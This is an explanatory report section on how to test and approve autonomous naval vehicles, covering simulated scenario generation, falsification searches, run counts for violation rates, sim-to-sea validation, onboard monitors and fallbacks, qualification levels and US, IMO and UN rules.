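Even a fast simulator cannot cover every combination of conditions. Suppose the team varies the boat's speed, direction, starting position and time of appearance, as well as the strength of the current and the sonar error. Ten values of each make a million combinations, which would take one computer almost two years at a minute per run.

One solution is for people who know the waters to write the scenarios. A fisherman might describe a trawler that stops in the middle of area A with its nets out while a ferry passes along the shipping lane. A random process would hardly ever produce this combination. Hand-written scenarios are also easy to rerun after every change to the software. But they cover only situations their writers thought of, and a pass rate over 200 of them depends on how many hard ones the writers included.

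Random sampling draws each quantity from a range of values, ideally in the proportions found at sea. For example, the team could take boat speeds and routes from ships' radio position reports. Only this method leads directly to an estimate of how often violations will happen, but it wastes much of the computing because in most runs the boat passes at a distance and nothing happens.

*Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* reduces wasted simulation in two steps. It generates candidate encounters with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly over the possible values than random draws do, and then applies fixed rules to select the hazardous ones. The measured violation rate therefore applies to hazardous encounters, not to all encounters. If 400 of 10,000 candidates are hazardous and the vehicle violates a constraint in 4 of them,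 the rate is 1 per cent of hazardous encounters but 0.04 per cent of all encounters. The lower figure assumes that the 9,600 discarded encounters were harmless.

Falsification is a deliberate search for violations. The search starts with an ordinary situation and changes it to lower the robustness. For example, the scaled robustness for constraint 6 might be 0.20 when a boat crosses at 5 metres a second and 0.14 when it crosses at 6, so the search keeps the higher speed. If changing the boat's direction then raises the robustness to 0.17, the search discards that change and tries another. It stops when the robustness falls below zero, and the engineers can then replay the violation.

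Adaptive stress testing is a related method in which a learning program controls the vehicle's surroundings and gets a reward for making the vehicle fail. The reward is larger for likely events, because otherwise the program would find unrealistic failures, such as six boats converging on the vehicle at full speed. Researchers have applied the method to collision avoidance for aircraft and ships. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which concerns systems whose internal workings the tester cannot see, cites several studies of the method. Such systems are common because navies and ship owners often buy navigation software without its source code.

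### A search that also estimates what it has not tried

An ordinary falsification search that finds no violation leaves the team unsure what to conclude. Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2023) address this in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. Their method ends when it either finds a situation in which the ship breaks a requirement or covers the whole range of situations to a confidence level the team has chosen.

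Writing each requirement in STL lets the simulator calculate a robustness score for every run. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, then estimates the scores of untested situations. It assumes that similar situations have similar scores, and the uncertainty of each estimate grows with the distance from the nearest run. After every run, the program updates the model and uses it to choose the next situation, favouring those with low estimated robustness or high uncertainty.

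An example with a single quantity, the speed of a boat that crosses the vehicle's path, shows how this works. Before any runs, suppose the team expects a scaled robustness of about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. It also assumes that the scores at two speeds d metres a second apart have a correlation of exp(−d²/8), which is 0.88 for speeds 1 metre a second apart and almost zero for speeds 8 apart. The first two runs, at 2 and 10 metres a second, give scores of 0.30 and 0.05. The model then makes these estimates:

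| Boat's speed (m a second) | Estimated robustness | Standard deviation | Estimate minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.22 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

A common rule is to run the situation with the lowest value in the last column. Here that is the one at 7 metres a second, although the estimate is lower at 9. Suppose the run at 7 gives −0.04, a violation. The slow boat never got near the vehicle and the fast one crossed well ahead of it, but the boat in between arrived at the same time as the vehicle. A tester who tried only the slowest and fastest boats would have missed the violation. If the run at 7 had shown no violation, the program would have continued until every value in the last column was above zero.

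Torben and colleagues tested the method on a collision avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. They wrote requirements for keeping a safe distance, complying with the collision regulations and carrying out the mission. They report that the method completed its verification in a feasible time and found failures that would have been difficult to detect by hand or by running every combination.

The result is promising, but it comes from one case study. The confidence level is also only as reliable as the model's assumption that scores change smoothly. Collision avoidance software often switches abruptly, for instance from passing ahead of a boat to passing behind it, so two almost identical encounters can have very different scores. If the vehicle failed only for boats travelling at 6.9 to 7.0 metres a second, the model might wrongly predict from successful runs at 6.5 and 7.5 that every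 speed between them was safe. The method also needs more runs as the team varies more quantities, because there are more combinations to cover.

### How many runs are enough

Random sampling requires weaker assumptions. If a vehicle violates a constraint in a fraction p of situations, the chance that n independent runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 2,995, this is 0.04996, just under 5 per cent. A team that sees no violation in 2,995 runs can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For the same confidence at other low rates, n has to be about three divided by the rate, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs.

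The same 2,995 runs can test all six of the vehicle's constraints together if the team counts a run as a violation whenever the vehicle breaks any of them. The pass rule can also allow a few violations.

| Violations allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for no violations, sees one and carries on to 4,740 runs in the hope that there will be no more. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. If the engineers instead repair the software after the violation, they have to start the count again from zero, because the earlier runs tested the old software.

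At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a navy that sent out 500 such missions a year could expect a violation every two years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the constraint. It might be acceptable for a brief approach to 950 metres from a fishing boat, but hardly for an attack on a hospital ship. With STL robustness, the team can set separate limits for small and large violations.

The figure also applies only to the kinds of situation the team sampled. Suppose the simulated boats never exceed 15 knots, but one real mission in twenty meets a fast ferry. The 2,995 runs wouldn't test how the vehicle responds to fast ferries. If it failed every time it met one, its real violation rate would be about 5 per cent, fifty times the limit the test seemed to establish. More runs with the same slow boats wouldn't reveal this.

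A team cannot put runs from a falsification search into this formula. The search favours situations that are close to a violation, so 20 violations in 200 runs do not mean a rate of 10 per cent at sea. Nor do 2,995 search runs without a violation show that a vehicle is safer than one that completes 2,995 ordinary runs without one, unless the search has looked everywhere. Each run depends on the ones before it, so 2,900 of them could be small variations of the same encounter with a boat from the north, while the vehicle would have failed against a boat from the west.

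Biased sampling can still give a valid rate if the team knows exactly how large the bias is. In importance sampling, for example, the team could decide in advance to draw fast boats ten times as often as they occur at sea and then give each of those runs a tenth of the weight. Otherwise, it works best to use falsification to find faults while engineers can still correct them, and random sampling to estimate the rate once the software is final.

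### Passes that mislead

A vehicle can satisfy every constraint by doing nothing. In the NPS design, any exception ends the goal, so a vehicle whose software reports an exception whenever it detects a faint noise will seldom come near a boat. The pass rule therefore also needs to check whether the vehicle performs its task. Suppose three versions of the software go through the same 2,995 runs.

| Version | Runs with a violation | Runs in which the vehicle finished Goal 1 |
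|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12% |
| B | 0 | 91% |
| C | 3 | 96% |

A test of the constraints alone cannot distinguish A from B. Torben and colleagues require the vessel to carry out its mission, which addresses this, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a test might also score efficiency. The team should keep the constraint and mission results separate, because in a combined score, finishing more searches could make up for version C's three violations.

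The vehicle should sometimes abandon a search, such as when a boat anchors in the middle of area A. A fair test therefore counts completed searches only among the runs where a safe search was possible. The team can identify these runs from the boats' true positions.

The monitor should keep running after the vehicle aborts its mission. A vehicle that then drifts into the shipping lane is a danger to ships, even though constraint 4 no longer applies.

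A pass can also be misleading if the developers know the test scenarios. Suppose every boat in a set of 200 scenarios happens to approach from the open sea. Engineers who correct the software until it passes all 200 may produce a vehicle that always turns towards the shore, which would be unsafe near a harbour. This can happen without cheating, simply through repeated correction against the same examples.

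The effect is stronger if the software learns from the scenarios directly. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses falsification during training, so the controller practises on encounters in which it breaks the rules. This is a sensible way to train, but those encounters can no longer serve as a test. The remedy in both cases is to generate new scenarios after the developers have frozen the software, and preferably to have somebody else do it. One possible tester is DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. Its *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* describes a research project to develop an automatic tool for large-scale simulation tests, which are needed because trials at sea alone cannot provide enough assurance.

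A vehicle may also pass because nothing tested the constraint. If a boat comes close enough for the constraint to apply in only one run in ten, 2,995 runs contain about 300 encounters. If there are no violations, the runs support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 per mission, but only below about 1 in 100 per encounter. The per-encounter rate is the relevant one if the navy later sends the vehicle to a busier bay, where it meets a boat on every mission. A monitor should therefore count how often each constraint applied and how often the vehicle took each branch of its orders.

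Testers can search for situations that raise these counts. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) is about searching for route points that make a vessel adapt its own behaviour. For the search-and-sample mission, a similar search could shift the boundary of area A until the vehicle had to use each of its exception branches.

The team can also check the test itself by planting a fault, which software engineers call mutation testing. For example, it could change the vehicle's limit for constraint 6 from 1,000 metres to 1,000 feet, about 305 metres, and repeat the runs. If the altered vehicle still passes, either the scenarios contain too few close encounters or the monitor doesn't work, perhaps because it reports success whatever happens. The original pass would then be weak evidence that the vehicle obeys the constraint.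 This check requires only another set of runs.

### Measuring how hard a scenario is

All these results depend on how difficult the scenarios are. A vehicle that makes no mistakes in 2,995 runs on a calm, empty sea has achieved less than one that makes no mistakes in 300 runs with decoys and a failing radio. The NPS group ranks its four naval missions by how far away and how long the vehicle must work, how it works with people, and how much force it may use. This ranking gives a rough scale of difficulty, from helping a sailor close to the ship to protecting friendly forces from an enemy who uses deception.

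The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, wants to replace rough scales with measurement. Its programme Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform in it, according to DARPA's *ASIMOV*. The programme is not developing any autonomous vehicles.

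In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for a systematic breakdown of the ethical values involved, practical ways of evaluating a system against them, methods for quantifying the results, and a prototype that does the evaluation. The teams also have to build software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. For the hospital-ship mission, the software might vary how closely the false signals resemble a warship's, how much time there is to decide, and whether the radio link works. Advisers on ethical, legal and social questions guide the teams.

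DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) announced one to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. Another team consists of the defence company Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The company CoVar received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Duality AI (2025), which makes simulation software, said it had joined the teams of CoVar and another company, Kitware.

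The programme's public descriptions consist of aims and contract awards, and no team appears to have published benchmark scores, so it is too early to say whether any of the seven approaches works. Having several is a good idea because if two teams rank the same scenarios very differently, at least one is not measuring what DARPA wants.

The hardest problem may be that scenarios can be difficult for different reasons. The hospital-ship mission is difficult because an enemy is hiding the facts. Everyone agrees that the robots should hold fire, so testers can check whether they do. The pirate mission becomes difficult for another reason once the pirates take hostages into their boat, because experienced officers could know all the facts and still disagree about whether to shoot. Testers then can't mark a machine right or wrong without first taking a side. A single difficulty score would not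 distinguish deception from disagreement, so a system that was good at seeing through decoys might appear ready for decisions about hostages.

The programme also may not measure ethics at all. DARPA defines military operational values as the principles, standards or qualities considered important that guide military personnel, and it treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. A system could score well on that part by faithfully following an unlawful order. The NPS group would probably be less concerned, since it wants people to make the moral decisions and vehicles to obey them. Even so, the benchmark would need scenarios where the right response is to refuse or to ask again.

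ASIMOV's scenario generators could be useful even if nobody agrees on a difficulty score. Testers could use them to produce new scenarios after a developer has frozen its software, which would make it harder to tune a system to the test. But the generators will vary only the features their designers included. If none of them has a setting for pirates who raise their hands, a system could pass every variation and still fire on a crew that had surrendered.

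## Confirming the results on hardware and approving deployment

A vehicle that completes 2,995 simulated runs without a violation is ready for trials on real hardware, but not yet for approval. The result holds at sea only if the simulator resembles the sea in the ways that matter to each constraint.

### Judging the simulator one constraint at a time

A simulator can be accurate enough to test one constraint but not another. It may predict the vehicle's depth to within half a metre, which is good enough for constraint 4, while its simulated sonar detects boats that a real sonar would miss. Realistic graphics don't show whether the depth or sonar simulation is accurate. For each constraint, the team has to compare simulated and measured traces on the quantity that the constraint uses.

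For constraint 6, that quantity is the distance to the nearest detected boat. The team could take the vehicle to a closed stretch of water and have a crewed boat drive past it. The boat records its own position by satellite, and acoustic beacons on the seabed track the vehicle. Afterwards, the team feeds the boat's recorded path and the measured current into the simulator, runs the same vehicle software and compares the closest approaches. Five trials might give these results:

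| Trial | Closest approach in simulation | Closest approach measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,180 m | 1,150 m | −30 m |
| 2 | 1,240 m | 1,260 m | +20 m |
| 3 | 1,090 m | 1,020 m | −70 m |
| 4 | 1,310 m | 1,300 m | −10 m |
| 5 | 1,150 m | 1,090 m | −60 m |

The real vehicle came 30 metres closer to the boat on average than the simulator predicted, and 70 metres closer in the worst trial. The team can allow for this by requiring the simulated vehicle to stay at least 1,070 metres away instead of 1,000. Any of the 2,995 runs in which it came closer than 1,070 metres would no longer count as a pass.

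Five trials are too few to show that 70 metres is a safe allowance. Even if conditions stay the same, a sixth trial has a one in six chance of producing a larger gap than any of the first five. After 59 trials, the team could say with 95 per cent confidence that the largest gap it had seen covers at least 95 per cent of encounters.

If the gap has a known cause, such as a real sonar that misjudges distance more than the simulated one, correcting the simulator is better than widening the margin. The team then needs new trials to check the correction, because the trials it was based on would overstate the simulator's accuracy.

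Averages over a whole track can hide a brief, large gap between the simulated and real positions. If they differ by 5 metres for three hours, and by 70 metres during the one minute when the vehicle turns away from the boat, the average difference is still about 5 metres.

Constraint 5 requires a comparison of rates. Suppose the simulated sonar misses 1 vessel in 20 and the real one misses 4 out of 40. The team needs more passes before it can conclude that the simulator understates the sonar's miss rate, because a sonar that misses 1 in 20 on average would still miss at least 4 out of 40 about 14 per cent of the time.

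In a 2020 paper, Daniel Fremont and colleagues measured how often simulated results recur on a real self-driving car. They simulated encounters between the car and a pedestrian, selected some in which the car behaved safely and some in which it did not, and repeated them on a closed track in California with a dummy as the pedestrian. About 63 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

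The simulator was therefore a good way to choose track tests but a poor substitute for them. About 1 simulated pass in 15 turned out to be unsafe, and a team that wants a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 cannot ignore an error of that size. These figures come from a small number of tests with one car, and the researchers picked the cases deliberately, so they are not rates for ordinary driving.

The unsafe cases that did not recur on hardware still deserve attention. If a pedestrian arrives half a second later than in the simulation, a collision may become a near miss, and the next attempt may end in a collision.

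### From the laboratory to open water

Hardware moves into the test in stages, so that cheap tests find most faults before a boat crew is involved.

| Stage | What is real | What is still artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The vehicle's computers, and sometimes its sensors or motors | The water, the traffic and most sensor readings |
| Tank or closed track | The whole vehicle and its movement | Distances, obstacles and weather |
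| Supervised trial | The vehicle, the sea and some of the traffic | A crew stands by to take over |

Hardware-in-the-loop tests are good for finding timing errors. On a desktop computer, the software may process a sonar image in 0.2 seconds. The vehicle's smaller computer also has to steer and plan the search, so images may queue until the latest result is 40 seconds old. A boat approaching at 5 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time, twice the 100 metres that the planner allowed for sonar error. Testers can also cut the power to the sonar or delay its messages, which would be dangerous to try for the first time at sea.

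In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Brutzman described a virtual underwater world that exchanged data in real time with the software of the NPS group's vehicle Phoenix, so that the robot could run missions in the laboratory. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues recommended tests with hardware and software in the loop as part of a process for qualifying naval robots.

In a tank, the vehicle has to cope with real water, worn motors and a draining battery. The distance limit in constraint 6 is too long for a tank, so the team can reduce it to 10 metres and check that the vehicle turns away from an obstacle, but echoes from the walls make the sonar behave differently than in open water. Testing a car on a closed road track is more informative because the dummies, distances and speeds can all be full size.

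A supervised trial takes place in real waters, with a crew nearby that can order the vehicle to stop. The team can begin with a stricter limit, such as 1,500 metres, and with boats whose skippers know about the trial. If the crew stops the vehicle when it is 1,100 metres from a boat and still approaching, nobody knows whether it would have turned in time. The team can replay the encounter in the simulator. If that doesn't settle the question, the team should count the run as a failure, because otherwise a vehicle that doesn't turn in time could pass the trial if the crew always stopped it early.

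Sea trials can't replace simulated runs, because thirty encounters without a violation are only enough evidence for a violation rate below about 1 in 10. It is more practical to use simulation for the large number of runs and sea trials to establish how far to trust the simulated results.

### What has been tested at sea

The group's three levels of control worked on both Phoenix and Aries during missions in the water. According to the group, neither vehicle had ethical constraints or an exception branch in its orders. The missions are therefore evidence that a robot can follow a sequence of goals and take the right branch after a success or failure. They did not test whether a robot at sea will notice that it is about to break a constraint, stop what it is doing and take the exception branch.

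The group does not appear to have published a sea trial of that kind since. Other researchers have tested parts of the problem. Giorgio Kufoalor and colleagues reported in 2020 on North Sea trials in which an autonomous surface vessel had to follow the collision regulations, including when other vessels made an encounter more dangerous. The vessel used position reports that other vessels broadcast by radio, so the trials tested its manoeuvres much more than its ability to detect boats that don't broadcast. Dietrich and colleagues tested their monitor on real vessels in 2026, but only at tank scale.

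Three short trials would fill much of the gap for the search-and-sample mission. In the first, a boat anchors in the middle of area A, and the vehicle should report an exception and go to Goal 4. In the second, the boat stays 3,000 metres away, and the vehicle should finish its search. A vehicle that stops for everything would fail this trial. In the third, a technician disables the sonar by remote command, and the vehicle should report an exception although no boat is near. It would fail if it relied on the sonar without checking it.

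### Monitors and fallback actions on board

A monitor on the vehicle relies only on sensor readings, so it will sometimes have to report a constraint as undecided. The orders should state how long the vehicle may then continue and what it should do afterward.

Engineers try to keep such a monitor small and separate from the software it checks. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs the system until a simple check finds it outside safe limits, and then a simpler, better-tested controller takes over. The complicated controller can therefore be a neural network that nobody can prove correct, as long as the check and the backup controller both work.

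The F-16 fighter uses a system of this type. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots since 2014. Its designers gave avoiding interference with the pilot a higher priority than avoiding the ground, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting normal flying. The same could happen to an underwater vehicle's system if it reported an exception on every dive. However, the F-16 system's task is easier than the one constraint 6 imposes, because terrain is mapped and doesn't move.

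The monitor is least useful when a sensor that a constraint depends on fails silently, as a sonar can. The vehicle can check for a failed sonar by looking for an echo that must be there, such as the seabed's. If that echo disappears in water of known depth, the sonar has probably failed.

What the vehicle should do next depends on which sensor it has lost.

| Failed equipment | Constraints the vehicle can no longer check | Possible fallback | Remaining danger |
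|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 5 and 6 | Stay deep, go to an agreed quiet area and surface there | An unseen boat at the surface |
| Navigation | 1, and the lane distance in 4 | Stay below 20 metres, then surface for a satellite fix | Surfacing in the shipping lane |
| Depth sensor | The depth in 4 | Use a second depth sensor and move away from the lane | Hitting the seabed |

Keeping below 20 metres is a useful fallback when navigation fails, because constraint 4 allows a vehicle to be anywhere at that depth. Many underwater vehicles ascend immediately in an emergency, but this would be a bad choice after a sonar failure because the vehicle would rise through traffic it could not detect.

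A fallback action has already made a road accident worse. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, normally a sensible response to a collision, and dragged her about six metres because its software had not identified where she was. Fallback actions therefore need their own constraints and tests, including tests in which the vehicle has incorrect information about its surroundings.

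### Records that survive the vehicle

When an underwater vehicle sinks, its log usually sinks with it, so the worst missions are often missing from the recovered logs. Suppose a navy runs 100 missions and 96 vehicles return with no violations in their logs. The other four may have hit ships, become tangled in nets or simply flooded. Without other evidence, an analyst should count all four as possible violations, so the violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent.

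Large ships carry a voyage data recorder with a capsule that floats free if the ship sinks. A small vehicle could release a similar buoy, or send a short satellite report whenever it surfaces, giving the outcome of each goal, the closest distance to any contact and the state of its sensors. An enemy might recover the buoy and read the navy's orders, so the navy would need to encrypt its contents.

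The NPS group proposes archiving each mission's orders, telemetry (the vehicle's running record of its position, speed and condition) and sensor records so that people can repeat the tests. Brutzman and colleagues also want reviewers to study the logs and the results of test scenarios after each mission and use them to improve the system. With an archive, engineers could run a new version of the detection software on sonar recordings from old missions to see whether it finds boats that the old version missed.

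Recordings are less useful for testing manoeuvres. If the new software turns away 30 seconds earlier than the old version did, the rest of the recording shows what the sonar detected on a path the vehicle would no longer take. The team then has to rebuild the encounter in a simulator, which it can do only if the archive also includes the water current, the other boat's true track and the exact software version.

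### Four levels of qualification

All this evidence has to lead to a decision about what the vehicle may do. Brutzman and colleagues suggest modelling that decision on the US Navy's qualification cards, which record the skills a sailor has demonstrated. Their scheme defines four levels for robots.

| Level | What the vehicle may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Help to save lives in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
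| 2. Intermediate | Help to save lives far from the commander | Search and rescue |
| 3. Advanced | Save lives or use lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Counter-piracy |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where an enemy interferes or deceives, with a person confirming targets and authorising lethal force | Protecting friendly forces |

The comparison with sailors is sensible because it bases permission on demonstrated performance instead of a manufacturer's description. A commander also trusts a crew because it has qualified for the task, can acknowledge the orders or refuse them as impossible, and can tell how the task is going. These reasons apply to a robot too.

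The levels specify missions but not pass marks, so somebody still has to decide how many violations a Level 1 vehicle may commit in a given number of runs. They also combine several skills into one scale. A vehicle that is excellent at recognising decoys might qualify for Level 4 and still lack the Level 1 skill of operating safely near a swimmer. A navy could avoid this by making every vehicle pass the lower levels first. At Level 4, a person has to confirm the target, so the test has to include the officer, the radio link and the photographs the officer will see. If the officer approves nine out of ten false classifications, the officer and vehicle have failed as a team, however well the vehicle performed.

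A robot's qualification card should name its software version and expire when that version changes, because an update can change the robot's skills. A sailor keeps his skills when his ship is refitted, so his qualification usually remains valid.

### What the US directive requires

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current structure dates from 2012. The copy in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* shows that the directive does not cover unarmed platforms. It would therefore apply to the armed vehicle in the pirate mission but not to the search-and-sample vehicle, even though that vehicle could collide with a fishing boat.

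DoD Directive 3000.09 requires hardware and software verification and realistic testing for the systems it covers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* summarises the 2023 version as requiring systems to demonstrate their performance and reliability under realistic conditions. After a change to the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. The directive does not set a minimum number of test runs or a maximum rate of violations.

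According to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. The NPS missions, with their human checkpoints, would probably qualify. Whether they should depends on how much of a real choice the person has, and the definitions do little to settle that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A designer therefore has an incentive to use whichever term attracts less scrutiny.

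Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for still allowing waivers. Outsiders can hardly judge how well the senior review works. No weapon was publicly known to have gone through it by 2019, and Lawfare found no evidence that this had changed by 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined that autumn to say which systems had been reviewed. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but the department could publish how many reviews it had held and how many systems it had rejected without revealing those weaknesses.

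The 2023 text of the directive may no longer apply when a vehicle comes up for approval. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September 2026, and calls the new schedule the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

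The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing and evaluating AI systems within 120 days, by 3 October. These could matter more than new definitions, because teams could use them to compare results. But the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate", so companies and critics may never see the methods.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the bill becomes law, a program that drafts orders for an armed vehicle might need its own evidence. The hospital-ship file, with its one faulty link to the attack, is a good reason to include such programs.

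People may not follow a policy after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But a navy needs logs from deployed vehicles to find out whether the violation rate from its simulations was right.

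### Rules for ships and cars

In 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships, and it plans a mandatory version for 2032. The code sets goals, such as keeping a proper lookout, and lets the builder and the country whose flag the ship flies choose much of the evidence that the ship meets them. Each ship needs a defined operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which its automatic systems may control it, and fallback states for when it can't stay within the envelope.

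Regulations for road vehicles are more specific about simulation. A UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer may use simulated results in this argument if it shows that the simulator is credible for the purpose. Authorities audit the manufacturer and test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles after approval.

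| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | IMO code | Draft UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Armed US military systems | Cargo ships | Road vehicles with automated driving systems |
| Force | Binding within the department | Voluntary | Binding on countries that apply it, once in force |
| Simulation | No fixed role | Can support the case, subject to the flag state | Accepted if the manufacturer shows that it is credible |
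| Real tests | Realistic tests before fielding | Largely for the flag state to decide | Track and road tests |

The draft UN regulation is closest to the method described here, because it requires the manufacturer to justify the simulator as well as the vehicle. None of the three covers an underwater survey robot, so its owner has to set the standard. Adopting the road rules' requirement for a credible simulator would add little work, since the team needs trials anyway.

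### Approving the search-and-sample mission

For the running example, an officer could reasonably ask for the following evidence. The numbers are illustrative, as before.

| Subject | Evidence that would support approval | Changes that require a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | A check of all 75 runs; the officer's own classification of sample tracks | Any new goal, branch, limit or area |
| Position (1) | Error below 200 m at every satellite fix on 59 dives | New navigation equipment; stronger currents |
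| Equipment (2 and 3) | The built-in tests find planted faults | A new device or a new version of its software |
| Shipping lanes (4) | Simulated runs, plus measured tracks near a mock lane | A new search behaviour; a lane that moves |
| Detection (5) | 59 passes without a miss in each sea state | A new sonar; rougher or noisier water |
| Contacts (6) | 2,995 simulated runs that stay outside 1,070 m, plus trials with boats | New control software; faster or denser traffic |
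| Fallback actions | Trials with the sonar and navigation disabled | Any change to the monitor or the emergency equipment |
| Records | A recovered log that matches the beacons' record | A new recorder or file format |

The 1,070-metre figure depends on 59 trials having confirmed the gap between results in the simulator and results at sea. If a later trial shows a gap of 90 metres, the officer should ask for 1,090 metres. The team can recalculate the result from its stored runs without new simulations.

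Testing everything after every change would be safest for other people at sea, but it would discourage engineers from correcting small faults. A recent US memorandum on counter-drone weapons is meant to avoid this problem. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Approval authorities must also treat delay as a risk, which makes more sense for a base under drone attack than for a seabed survey that can usually wait a month.

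The hard part of applying such a rule is deciding which changes are material. If the planner moves area A ten kilometres onto a ferry route, the software and vehicle stay the same, but the traffic, depth and current change. That is a new use, and the old results for constraint 6 don't cover it. Fitting a heavier battery could slow the vehicle's turns and use up the margin, even though it looks like routine maintenance. For each change, the team can identify which measured quantities it could affect and repeat the tests for those. If nobody can tell, as is often the case when engineers retrain a neural network, the team should repeat all the tests.

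ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says the same memorandum provides for interim approvals, with conditions or time limits, where tests point to a low or manageable risk. An interim approval would suit the survey vehicle too. It might cover ten missions in quiet water within six months, with a support boat nearby and the 1,500-metre limit from the trials. The officer could then compare the ten logs with the simulator's predictions before deciding whether to let the vehicle work alone at 1,000 metres. If the vehicle failed to return from any mission, he should not approve a replacement until somebody had found out why.
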